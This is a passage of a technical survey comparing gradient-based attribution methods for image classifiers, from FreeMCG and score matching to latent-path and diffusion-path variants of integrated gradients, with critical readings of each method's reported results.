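Kim and colleagues compared attribution methods on a ResNet-50 using ROAD, a removal test by Rong and colleagues that fills the holes with a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet and on chest X-rays, the classifier's performance fell faster when pixels were removed in FreeMCG's order than when they were ranked by the raw gradient, IG or gradient times input. In the supplement to the 2025 conference version, however, RISE did better than FreeMCG, and so did SHAP, which scores superpixels by hiding many combinations of them. Kim and colleagues say this is because removal methods naturally have an advantage in removal tests.

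The supplement also reports how much each map changes after a small disturbance to the image and how spread out the map's scores are, with lower values better for both.

| Method | Average change after a disturbance | Spread (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1.09 | 10.40 |
| IG | 1.32 | 10.08 |
| Gradient times input | 1.43 | 10.05 |
| RISE | 0.68 | 10.53 |
| SHAP | 9.11 | 10.58 |
| FreeMCG | 0.40 | 10.41 |

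FreeMCG is the most stable, but its scores are as spread out as the raw gradient's.

The evaluation of FreeMCG lacks a comparison with SmoothGrad. If FreeMCG used noisy copies without denoising them, the covariance of pixels and scores would, with enough copies, be proportional to the SmoothGrad map, by a standard identity for Gaussian noise. The two methods therefore differ mainly in whether a diffusion model shapes the noise, so comparing them would show what the diffusion model adds. A second control would replace the classifier's scores with random numbers. The resulting map would still be a weighted sum of differences between denoised images, so it might look region-like even though it contained no information about the classifier.

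FreeMCG can also produce counterfactual images by moving the photograph repeatedly in the estimated direction. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it changed the predicted class in 51.5% of them, compared with 85.8% and 61.7% for two diffusion methods that use the classifier's gradients. People rated its changes towards the new class as more noticeable, at 3.74 against 2.38 and 2.59. Kim and colleagues argue that the rival methods often change the prediction without changing anything meaningful in the image. But nearly half of FreeMCG's edits left the predicted class unchanged, and such edits are weak evidence about the classifier's decision.

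Their X-ray results have the same ambiguity as the two pixels. When FreeMCG turned a scan with an enlarged heart into a normal one, the ribs became more distinct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the classifier associates visible ribs with healthy scans. They may be right, but the diffusion model may also have made the ribs clearer as an accompanying change, as in other counterfactual images.

### Identical probabilities with different gradients

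The methods so far assume that the gradient contains information about the decision and needs only cleaning. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, question this for gradients of class scores. Take any function $h(x)$ of the image and add it to the score of every class. The probabilities stay the same, because the new factor cancels:

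$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+h(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

But the gradient of each score changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla h$. If $h$ is ten times the value of a corner pixel, each score's derivative with respect to that pixel rises by 10, although the class probabilities stay the same. Two classifiers that give every image the same probabilities can therefore have completely different maps.

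*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this on a VGG19. After the alteration, Grad-CAM maps computed from class scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image, but maps computed from probabilities stayed the same.

The gradient of a log-probability, or of the difference between two class scores, avoids the problem because $h$ cancels. FreeMCG also avoids it because its weights $e_c - p$ always sum to zero. Gradients of the training loss, which depends on probabilities, have another weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating term to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient.

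### A density model inside the classifier

Nobody adds such functions to an ordinary classifier on purpose, but training doesn't rule them out either. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why real gradients show any recognisable structure. Their answer starts from a second reading of the class scores. If $e^{S_c(x)}$ is proportional to the probability of finding image $x$ in class $c$, the softmax gives exactly the right class probabilities. The gradient then has a new meaning:

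$$\nabla S_c(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c)$$

The gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class. A map might outline a bird because the network has implicitly learned what birds look like, even if its decision depends on only some of that information.

To test this, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra training term called score matching, which fits the implied density to the real one by minimising

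$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{trace}\left(\nabla^2 S_c(x)\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla S_c(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

The first part makes the score curve downwards around real images, and the second keeps its slope small there. Srinivas and Fleuret trained another network with a term that has the opposite effect, and a third with only a penalty on the size of the gradient. They then followed each network's gradient from random starting images and checked how often a separate network recognised the result as the intended class.

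| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The networks with better implied densities also had cleaner gradient maps, and their maps did better in a test that removes the least important pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps from all four networks to explain the standard one. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradient did. Another classifier's map can only do this if it contains information that the classifiers share, such as where the object is.

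The experiment supports a link between implied density and clean gradients. But the gradient penalty did best in the table without explicitly modeling density, so making the classifier less sensitive may be enough.

### Robustness to unrealistic changes

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) develops this explanation. Gradients are perceptually aligned when people recognise them as showing relevant parts of an image. Researchers had noticed such gradients in networks trained to resist small disturbances. Srinivas and colleagues attribute them to robustness off the data manifold, meaning that the output hardly changes when an image is altered in unrealistic ways.

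For very small random noise, they prove that this robustness and tangent-space alignment are the same property. The share of the output's squared response that comes from off-manifold noise equals the share of the gradient's squared length outside the tangent space:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} = \frac{\lVert \nabla f - P\nabla f \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}$$

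In the two-pixel example, the gradient (1, 0) splits into (0.5, 0.5) along the manifold and (0.5, −0.5) across it, so both shares are one half.

Penalising the whole gradient mostly removes its off-manifold part, even though the penalty treats all directions alike. The classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell real images apart, but sensitivity off the manifold doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose the two-pixel classifier has the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Any weights that sum to 1 work equally well on real images, and the pair with the smallest squared length is (0.5, 0.5). Training with the penalty therefore favours a classifier that uses both pixels. Its raw gradient is the same as the earlier projected map, but it doesn't credit an unused pixel as that map did.

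Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to estimate the tangent space. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell while sensitivity to realistic changes stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity to realistic changes fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients were best at intermediate strengths, as measured by their similarity to a diffusion model's gradient of the log-density. The evaluation therefore also relied on a generative model.

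Their account differs from plain projection in how it treats the background. The tangent space includes realistic background changes, such as a swaying branch behind a bird. An ideal classifier ignores these changes if the background is unrelated to the class, so its gradient covers only the parts that distinguish the classes. In a test on digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added, a standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to this behaviour.

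### Adversarial training changes the classifier

Adversarial training is the best-known kind of robust training. At each step, an attack looks for the small disturbance $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's loss $L$, and the weights $\theta$ are then adjusted to reduce the loss on the disturbed image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

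In Bordt and colleagues' experiments on MNIST32, it raised the mean alignment ratio of the raw gradient from 0.31 to 0.68. Every method that reworks the map of an already trained classifier scored much lower, including gradient times input at 0.40.

But adversarial training changes the classifier, so the new map doesn't explain the original one. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. They took photographs that each network classified correctly and replaced the textures by style transfer, which repaints an image but keeps its outlines. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a standard network still recognised 7.3% of the repainted photographs, and a strongly adversarially trained one recognised 18.8%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from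 72.0% to 54.4%, but lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because a standard network that they stopped training early recognised only 7.2% of the repainted ones. SmoothGrad maps of the adversarially trained networks were sparser and followed the outlines of objects. These maps may be correct, but they would mislead a developer who wanted to know whether the original network relied on texture.

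Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combine adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After an early block, they blur each feature map $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mix the blurred channels with learned weights and add the result to the original:

$$A' = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G_\sigma(A))$$

The aim is to stop rapid fluctuations in the features from reaching the gradient. Bhusal and colleagues prove for a single-layer model, but not for deep networks, that the gradient map changes less between similar images when the activation function is less curved and the weights are smaller.

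The table shows their results for raw-gradient maps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The Gini index is higher when a map concentrates credit on fewer pixels. Output instability measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the class scores.

| Data and training | Accuracy | Gini index | Output instability (lower is better) | ROAD score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
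| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, standard | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training makes the maps sparser but less stable by this measure, and smoothing recovers most of the lost stability on ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10. Smoothing raises the ROAD score for the raw gradient but slightly lowers it for IG on ImageNette, from 0.40 to 0.38. Each row tests a map on its own classifier, so a higher score in the last row doesn't mean that the map is a better explanation of the standard network. The error rate on ImageNette also rises sharply, from 3.7% to 33.4%.

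Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate attribution maps for clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs from 1 to 5. Their trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for standard training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing added. On CIFAR-10, the network with smoothing makes about twice as many errors as the standard one.

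## Integrating gradients along a path through a variational autoencoder

Instead of cleaning a gradient, a generative model can decide where to compute it. IG takes gradients at darkened copies of the photograph. A latent path method encodes the baseline image and the photograph with a variational autoencoder (VAE), moves gradually from one latent code to the other and decodes the codes along the way. It then takes gradients at the decoded images, which should look more plausible than darkened ones. With $z(t)$ for the moving code and $D$ for the decoder, the score of pixel $i$ is

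$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(D(z(t)))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d D_i(z(t))}{dt}\,dt$$

This is the general path formula with $\gamma(t) = D(z(t))$, so it satisfies the dummy property, which projecting a gradient onto the tangent space can violate.

Suppose real two-pixel images all satisfy $x_2 = x_1^2$, so that the decoder is $D(z) = (z, z^2)$. The score is $x_1x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). IG's straight line gives each pixel ½. Moving $z$ from 0 to 1 instead gives

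$$R_1 = \int_0^1 z^2\,dz = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad R_2 = \int_0^1 z \cdot 2z\,dz = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The total is 1 either way. The second pixel gets more credit on the curve because it rises mostly near the end, when the first pixel is already bright.

### Enhanced IG

The simplest latent path is a straight line between the two codes:

$$z(t) = E(x') + t\,(E(x) - E(x'))$$

where $E$ is the encoder. Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, developed this method (EIG) mainly to study how cells splice RNA, and also tried it on handwritten digits. An autoencoder never reproduces its input exactly, so the decoded path starts and ends slightly off target. EIG adds short straight segments that join the real baseline and the real input to their reconstructions, which restores completeness.

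In the splicing task, the network took 1,357 features as input, which the researchers combined into 781 groups. With an all-zero baseline, ordinary IG found no significant groups, while the latent path found 85. A path that moves between neighbouring training examples, without an autoencoder, found 488. But when the baseline was a typical example of the comparison class, all the paths found similar numbers, with IG's straight line finding 621. Jha and colleagues caution that finding more features isn't necessarily better. Even so, a better baseline helped ordinary IG at least as much as a better path did.

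### Manifold IG

Equal steps in latent space can produce very unequal changes in the image. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, therefore measure the length of a step by how much the decoded image changes. A small step $dz$ changes the image by $J\,dz$, where $J$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, so its squared length is

$$\lVert J\,dz \rVert^2 = dz^\top G\,dz, \qquad G = J^\top J$$

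The matrix $G$ is called a Riemannian metric, and *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) is an early study of this geometry in VAEs. Manifold IG integrates gradients along the geodesic, the shortest path between the two codes under this metric.

The search for the geodesic starts with a straight line of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$. It keeps the two ends fixed and lowers the energy

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2\,\delta t}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\lVert D(z_{i+1}) - D(z_i)\rVert^2, \qquad \delta t = \frac{1}{T}$$

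Squaring penalises uneven steps. Two image changes of length 1 and 3 have squares that add up to 10, whereas two changes of length 2 give only 8. Each round of gradient descent moves the intermediate codes by

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \frac{\alpha}{\delta t}\,J^\top\big(D(z_{i+1}) - 2D(z_i) + D(z_{i-1})\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. This pulls each image towards the midpoint of its two neighbours, as far as the decoder allows. The search runs for up to 300 rounds.

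The geodesic may differ little from EIG's straight line. In the two-pixel example the code is a single number, so both methods follow the same curve and give the same map. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017), which introduced the search that Manifold IG adapts, found that VAEs trained on faces and house numbers had surprisingly little curvature, so straight lines in latent space were close to geodesics. Zaher and colleagues give the same explanation for why the two methods produce similar maps for one photograph.

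The shortest path can also pass through codes that match no real image. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg, 2024) points out that data manifolds easily have holes or separate pieces, which an ordinary latent space lacks. One remedy, described in *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces* (2020), is to include the decoder's uncertainty in the metric. Distances then grow where no images are encoded, so shortest paths tend to avoid those regions. Manifold IG's metric does not include this uncertainty.

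### Robustness to attacks on explanations

An attacker can change a map without changing the classification. The attack searches for an image that looks like the original and gets the same output, but whose map resembles that of an unrelated target photograph:

$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}}}\; \lVert R(x_{\text{adv}}) - R(x_{\text{target}})\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert S(x_{\text{adv}}) - S(x)\rVert^2$$

Zaher and colleagues ran this attack against IG on photographs of pets and flowers, using three classifiers for each. They measured the structural similarity between the maps from before and after the attack. Across the six settings, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 for IG, 0.52 to 0.69 for IG averaged over noisy copies, and 0.71 to 0.91 for Manifold IG.

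They also measured sensitivity, the largest change in the map after a small disturbance to the image, and infidelity, the squared error when the map is used to predict how the classifier's output responds to a disturbance. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Pets: sensitivity | Pets: infidelity | Flowers: sensitivity | Flowers: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
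| Blur IG | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| IG averaged over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

These differences are large, but the attack targeted IG's path, so Manifold IG was not tested against an attack designed for it. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may succeed. The robustness may also come from the VAE rather than the geodesic. A VAE tends to remove fine disturbances when it encodes an image, so the gradients are taken at nearly the same decoded images before and after the attack. EIG would share this benefit, but neither the attack test nor the table includes it.

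Zaher and colleagues also trained their classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions instead of the original photographs, so the decoder's images resembled the classifiers' training data. They added black and white images to the VAE's training data so that it could reproduce the baselines. Jha and colleagues' latent paths had a similar advantage, because their classifiers took the autoencoder's codes as input. A developer who wants to explain an existing classifier doesn't have this match between the classifier and the generative model.

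### MA-GIG

EIG and Manifold IG choose their paths without using the classifier, so the paths can cross regions where its gradient is large and erratic. Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind FreeMCG, apply this rule to latent numbers instead of pixels and call the method MA-GIG.

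The method encodes the baseline as $z'$ and the photograph as $z^*$, and starts at $z = z'$. At each step it decodes the current code, computes the classifier's gradient at the resulting image and converts it into a gradient for the latent numbers:

$$g = J^\top \nabla_x f(D(z))$$

Here $f$ is the class probability. MA-GIG then selects the 5% of latent numbers with the smallest $|g_j|$ and moves them towards the photograph's code:

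$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\,(z^*_j - z_j)$$

The other latent numbers stay where they are. After 200 steps, the method has a sequence of decoded images. It replaces the first with the real baseline and the last with the real photograph, and adds up

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{\partial f(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_i}\left(x^{(k+1)}_i - x^{(k)}_i\right)$$

For example, suppose raising the first latent number brightens two pixels equally, while raising the second brightens one pixel and darkens the other. If the pixel derivatives are 3 and 2, the latent gradients are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. MA-GIG moves the second latent number first, which changes both pixels, whereas Guided IG would move only the pixel with derivative 2.

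The latent numbers that affect the class most tend to move last. In the published algorithm, the final step sets every latent number to its target, regardless of distance. A latent number whose gradient stays large may therefore move the whole way in one step, and its attribution is then calculated with the gradient from just before that step. The total attribution still comes closer to completeness than Guided IG's, with an error 9.8% smaller on ImageNet, 33.0% smaller on pets and 30.9% smaller on flowers.

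### Why changing pixels separately leaves the manifold

Kim and colleagues argue that Guided IG's path leaves the data manifold because it changes some pixels and freezes the rest. For example, if two pixels are equal in every real image, changing only one of them immediately moves the image off the manifold.

They prove a general version using the reach $\tau$, a distance that is small when the manifold bends sharply. A short step of length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ that ends on the manifold is at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/(2\tau)$ from the tangent space at its endpoint. With a reach of 10 and a step of 0.1, this limit is 0.0005. A step of the same length at 45 degrees to the tangent space ends about 0.07 away from it, so its endpoint cannot be on the manifold.

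The proof covers only steps that start on the manifold, but Guided IG starts from a black image, which hardly resembles a photograph. The proof also doesn't show how far the path drifts in total or how much worse the gradients get.

For latent paths, Kim and colleagues assume a perfect autoencoder, meaning that it reproduces every real image exactly, every code decodes to a real image, and each latent number changes the image in an independent direction. Any latent path then stays on the manifold. This result applies equally to EIG and Manifold IG, so it can't explain why MA-GIG would outperform them.

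Real autoencoders don't meet these conditions. Kim and colleagues tried four, two of which come from versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The first of these two compresses a 256 by 256 pixel photograph into 4,096 numbers. In Stable Diffusion, a separate diffusion model learns which combinations of these numbers give realistic images. MA-GIG uses only the autoencoder, so its path can pass through combinations that give unrealistic images.

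MA-GIG's path images are closer to real ones than Guided IG's. On ImageNet with a ResNet18, 57% of them fell near real photographs in the classifier's feature space, compared with 40% for Guided IG. Their average perceptual distance from the input photograph was 0.475, compared with 0.665, though this measures similarity to one photograph rather than realism. But the average probability of the correct class along the path was only 0.051 for MA-GIG and 0.027 for Guided IG. These low probabilities are partly by design, since the path postpones the features that matter most. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate images look artificial.

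### Results on three datasets

Kim and colleagues tested the methods with three ordinary classifiers on datasets of pets and flowers and on 500 photographs from ImageNet. The main results for MA-GIG use an autoencoder from MAR, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The table shows DiffID scores, where higher is better. All the methods start from an all-zero baseline except IG², which builds a counterfactual one.

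| Data and classifier | IG | EIG | Manifold IG | Guided IG | IG² | MA-GIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.349 | 0.363 | 0.382 | 0.464 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Pets, Inception | 0.344 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.427 | 0.431 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.254 | 0.222 | 0.346 |
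| Flowers, Inception | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.082 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.182 | 0.271 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.304 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.277 | 0.257 | 0.328 |

MA-GIG has the best DiffID in eight of the nine settings and loses to IG² on pets with VGG16. Its advantage is mainly in insertion, where it is best in seven settings, compared with only four for deletion. When Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on 5,000 photographs with the ResNet18, MA-GIG kept its lead over Guided IG on DiffID (0.267 against 0.253), but Guided IG did better on deletion (0.068 against 0.076).

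EIG scores below plain IG in all nine settings, and Manifold IG does in eight. All three methods use the same baseline, so IG is close to the straight-line control that Kavak and Wachinger did not run for Manifold IG or MA-GIG. The comparison may be unfair to Manifold IG, because Kim and colleagues ran only two rounds of its geodesic search. Even with two rounds, Manifold IG took 46.5 seconds per photograph, compared with 5.1 for MA-GIG, 2.2 for Guided IG and 1.0 for IG.

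*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, which shares its authors with the MA-GIG paper, tested EIG and Manifold IG again. Neither improved on IG's DiffID score by more than about 0.01 in any setting. In the ROAD removal test, both scored below IG with all three classifiers.

Using decoded images is therefore not enough. On pets with a ResNet18, the latent line alone (0.360) and guidance alone (0.363) both score below IG (0.379), but the combination reaches 0.464. On ImageNet with the same network, most of the gain comes from guidance, which raises DiffID from 0.136 to 0.254. Moving guidance into latent space adds only 0.017.

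The combination may help because each latent number changes many neighbouring pixels together, rather than because of realism. If so, any other way of grouping pixels might also help the guided rule. Applying the rule to fixed patterns, such as coarse and fine waves, would test this without a generative model.

MA-GIG's maps also depend strongly on the classifier. In a randomisation test where higher scores are better, MA-GIG scored 0.625, Guided IG 0.308 and IG 0.073. Randomising the weights changes both the path and the gradients in MA-GIG and Guided IG, which gives them an advantage in this test over methods with a fixed path. In examples from the flower data, MA-GIG highlighted watermarks that often appear with certain species. The decoder evidently did not hide this cue, but Kim and colleagues did not remove the watermarks to check whether the classifier relied on them.

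### Dependence on the autoencoder

The choice of autoencoder can decide whether MA-GIG helps at all. On pets with a ResNet18, replacing MAR's autoencoder with the one from the image generator Kandinsky lowered DiffID from 0.464 to 0.385, barely above IG's 0.379. On ImageNet with the same classifier, MA-GIG scored 0.236 with Kandinsky's autoencoder and 0.247 with the one from the first version of Stable Diffusion, both below the 0.254 of Guided IG, which needs no autoencoder.

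Kim and colleagues attribute much of this to the training data. MAR's autoencoder was trained only on ImageNet and often did as well as or better than those trained on much larger web datasets. But the match between datasets doesn't explain everything, since Kandinsky's autoencoder was the best of the four on flowers with VGG16.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide for choosing an autoencoder. Kandinsky's autoencoder had the lowest error on ImageNet but also the lowest DiffID. Across all the datasets and classifiers, the average correlation of error with DiffID was 0.41, and with insertion it was 0.53. Larger errors therefore tended to accompany slightly better maps, though four autoencoders are too few to establish a trend. An autoencoder can reconstruct photographs accurately and still produce poor images from points between two codes, which make up most of the path.

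### Comparison with methods that need no autoencoder

Kim and colleagues report that MA-GIG has lower insertion scores on ImageNet than Grad-CAM and two methods that optimise masks, I-GOS and iGOS++. The mask methods have an advantage because they optimise for roughly what the insertion test measures. Grad-CAM's coarse maps reveal large connected regions, which also tends to raise insertion scores.

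Spectral IG is a closer comparison, because it changes only the path and starts from the same black baseline. Its DiffID is higher than MA-GIG's in seven of the nine settings, including 0.521 against 0.464 on pets with a ResNet18. MA-GIG scores higher on flowers with VGG16 and Inception. The scores come from separate papers, but both report nearly the same scores for IG on pets and flowers, so their tests on those datasets appear to match. On ImageNet, IG's scores differ between the papers by up to 0.023, which is less than Spectral IG's smallest lead there, 0.047. Spectral IG is also about four times as fast as MA-GIG.

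## Diffusion and flow paths, and tests of whether the generator helps

Instead of a straight line from black, IG can follow the sequence of images that a diffusion or flow model produces as it turns noise into a realistic image. The VAE methods mostly kept the black baseline image, but diffusion and flow methods start from noise, so they change both the baseline image and the path. In 2026, Kavak and Wachinger tested the two changes separately and found no consistent benefit from the generated path. A straight line from random noise did about as well or better.

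### From a photograph to noise and back

A flow model moves an image $x_t$ from noise at $t=0$ to a finished image at $t=1$ by following its learned velocity $v$:

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = v(x_t, t)$$

To explain a photograph, the software runs this equation backwards until it reaches the noise image from which the model would have generated it. It then runs forwards again and stores the images $x^{(0)}, \dots, x^{(K)}$. Small numerical errors make the path miss the photograph slightly, so the software replaces the last image with the real photograph. The map is the usual path sum:

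$$R_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial S_c(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_i}\left(x^{(k+1)}_i - x^{(k)}_i\right)$$

A diffusion model whose only randomness is in its starting point can supply a path in the same way. The sum satisfies the dummy property and approaches completeness as the steps get finer. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* found that, on small photographs of birds, the total was off by 19.3% with 10 steps, 5.3% with 50 and 1.3% with 200.

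That paper uses Rectified Flow, a way of training flow models that favours straight paths. It pairs noise images $z_0$ with photographs $z_1$ at random and trains the network to predict the direction of the line between them:

$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left\lVert v\big((1-t)z_0 + t z_1,\, t\big) - (z_1 - z_0)\right\rVert^2$$

The learned paths still bend, because the network can output only one velocity at each point. Suppose one line takes a pixel from 0 to 1 and another takes it from 1 to 0. They meet at ½ with velocities of 1 and −1, so the network learns the average, 0, and the paths turn away from each other instead of crossing. A second round of training, called Reflow, uses pairs that the first model generated. The lines between these pairs cross less, so the new paths are straighter.

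### Separating the baseline image from the path

Kavak and Wachinger write any path from a baseline image $x'$ to the photograph $x$ as a straight line plus a deviation:

$$\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x') + \xi(t), \qquad \xi(0) = \xi(1) = 0$$

By completeness, the baseline image fixes the total credit, so the deviation $\xi$ can only move credit from one pixel to another.

If the score is $x_1x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the two attributions sum to 1. Along the straight line, both pixels equal $t$. The derivative with respect to each pixel is the other's value, $t$, so each pixel gets $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 0.5$. If $x_1$ moves first, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, so $x_1$ gets nothing. Then $x_2$ moves while $x_1$ is 1, so it gets the full 1. The path matters only when the effect of one pixel depends on another, as it does here.

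A curved path can also credit a pixel that has the same value in the baseline image and the photograph. For example, if the model is $x_1x_2$, the baseline is (1, 0) and the photograph is (1, 1), only the second pixel differs. A straight path gives the first pixel a credit of 0 and the second a credit of 1. If the first pixel instead follows $1 - 1.2t(1-t)$, dimming to 0.7 halfway and then recovering, it gets 0.2 and the second gets 0.8. A generated path could therefore credit a black pixel even with a black baseline image, though the amount would depend on how the generator happened to change that pixel along the path. IG and Guided IG always give matching pixels zero credit because their paths don't change them.

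### DDPath

*Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024) introduced DDPath because the images on ordinary IG paths often look unlike the classifier's training data. DDPath draws images from a bell-shaped distribution around the photograph, reducing the noise along the path, and connects them with straight segments. The paper reports clearer maps and better scores than traditional path methods, and states that DDPath satisfies the usual axioms for attribution.

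Kavak and Wachinger dispute this. In the algorithm as they describe it, the centre of the distribution at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\hat\mu = \left(1 - \tfrac{t}{T}\right)\mu_\theta(x) + \tfrac{t}{T}\,\Sigma\,\nabla \log P_c(x_t)$$

Here $\mu_\theta(x)$ is the diffusion model's prediction from the photograph, $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, and the last factor is the classifier's gradient, whose weight grows along the path. Ordinary guided diffusion predicts from the current noisy image instead. Because DDPath predicts from the photograph, its images are separate draws around the photograph, and the last one is not guaranteed to match it.

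The more serious problem is the final step. The algorithm averages the gradients without multiplying each one by the pixel's change:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla S_c(x_t)$$

Suppose the score is $S(x) = x$ and the single pixel goes from 0 to ½. The score changes by ½, but every derivative is 1, so the algorithm gives the pixel a credit of 1. If the published algorithm produced the maps, they do not satisfy completeness.

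In the paper's own summary, the samples are also centred on the target image, which supports this description of the path. But Kavak and Wachinger report that the paper first defines the method with a proper path integral and only later drops the pixel changes, and that no official code is available, so it is unclear which version produced the published scores.

An average of gradients can still be a useful map. It assigns zero to pixels the classifier never uses, and it resembles SmoothGrad with noise partly shaped by the diffusion model and the classifier. The natural comparison for this version of DDPath is therefore SmoothGrad with the same number of gradients.

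### DiffIG

DiffIG uses a diffusion model to generate whole paths instead of the individual images on them. It builds on *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution* (Jeon, Jeong and Choi, 2023), which reduces noise by averaging attributions over random paths. That method is inspired by a stick-breaking process, which breaks a stick of length 1 into random pieces. The pieces determine how much of its total change a pixel makes at each step, so some pixels change early and others late. In the product example, a path on which $x_1$ jumps first attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, and a path on which $x_2$ jumps first does the reverse. Averaging over many such paths gives each ½.

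*Diffusion Integrated Gradients* (DiffIG; Kim, Lee and Choi, 2026) trains a diffusion model on stick-breaking paths in the latent space of a VAE. Other networks, trained for each dataset and classifier, score the partly generated paths and steer the diffusion model towards better ones. The method then averages the maps from several paths. Its advertised benefit is that a user can change the guidance without retraining the path generator. The paper reports a DiffID of 0.637 on pets and 0.430 on 500 images from Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

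Kavak and Wachinger object that one of the guidance networks learns to predict insertion confidence minus deletion confidence, which is what DiffID measures. They also cite the DiffIG paper's results, in which the method with all guidance switched off still reached 96% to 99% of the best DiffID in six settings. On pets with a VGG16, for example, the score fell from 0.639 to 0.633.

These objections partly offset each other. If guidance adds at most about 4%, training it on the test measure can't have inflated DiffID by much more than that, but guidance also explains little of DiffIG's performance. Averaging more paths raised DiffID substantially, and using only the path the guidance networks rated best did much worse than averaging.

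Switching off the guidance leaves the diffusion model and the VAE in place. A better control would average stick-breaking paths drawn directly in the same latent space, without the diffusion model. Kavak and Wachinger tested stick-breaking paths, but in pixel space and from a noise image, so their result does not settle whether the diffusion model helps.

On a separate measure, the correlation between the credit given to random sets of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed, DiffIG scored −0.0025 and Guided IG scored −0.0093. Both scores are close to zero, but the test used absolute attributions, which treat evidence for and against the class alike. This could weaken the correlation for any method.

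### Transport-geodesic attribution

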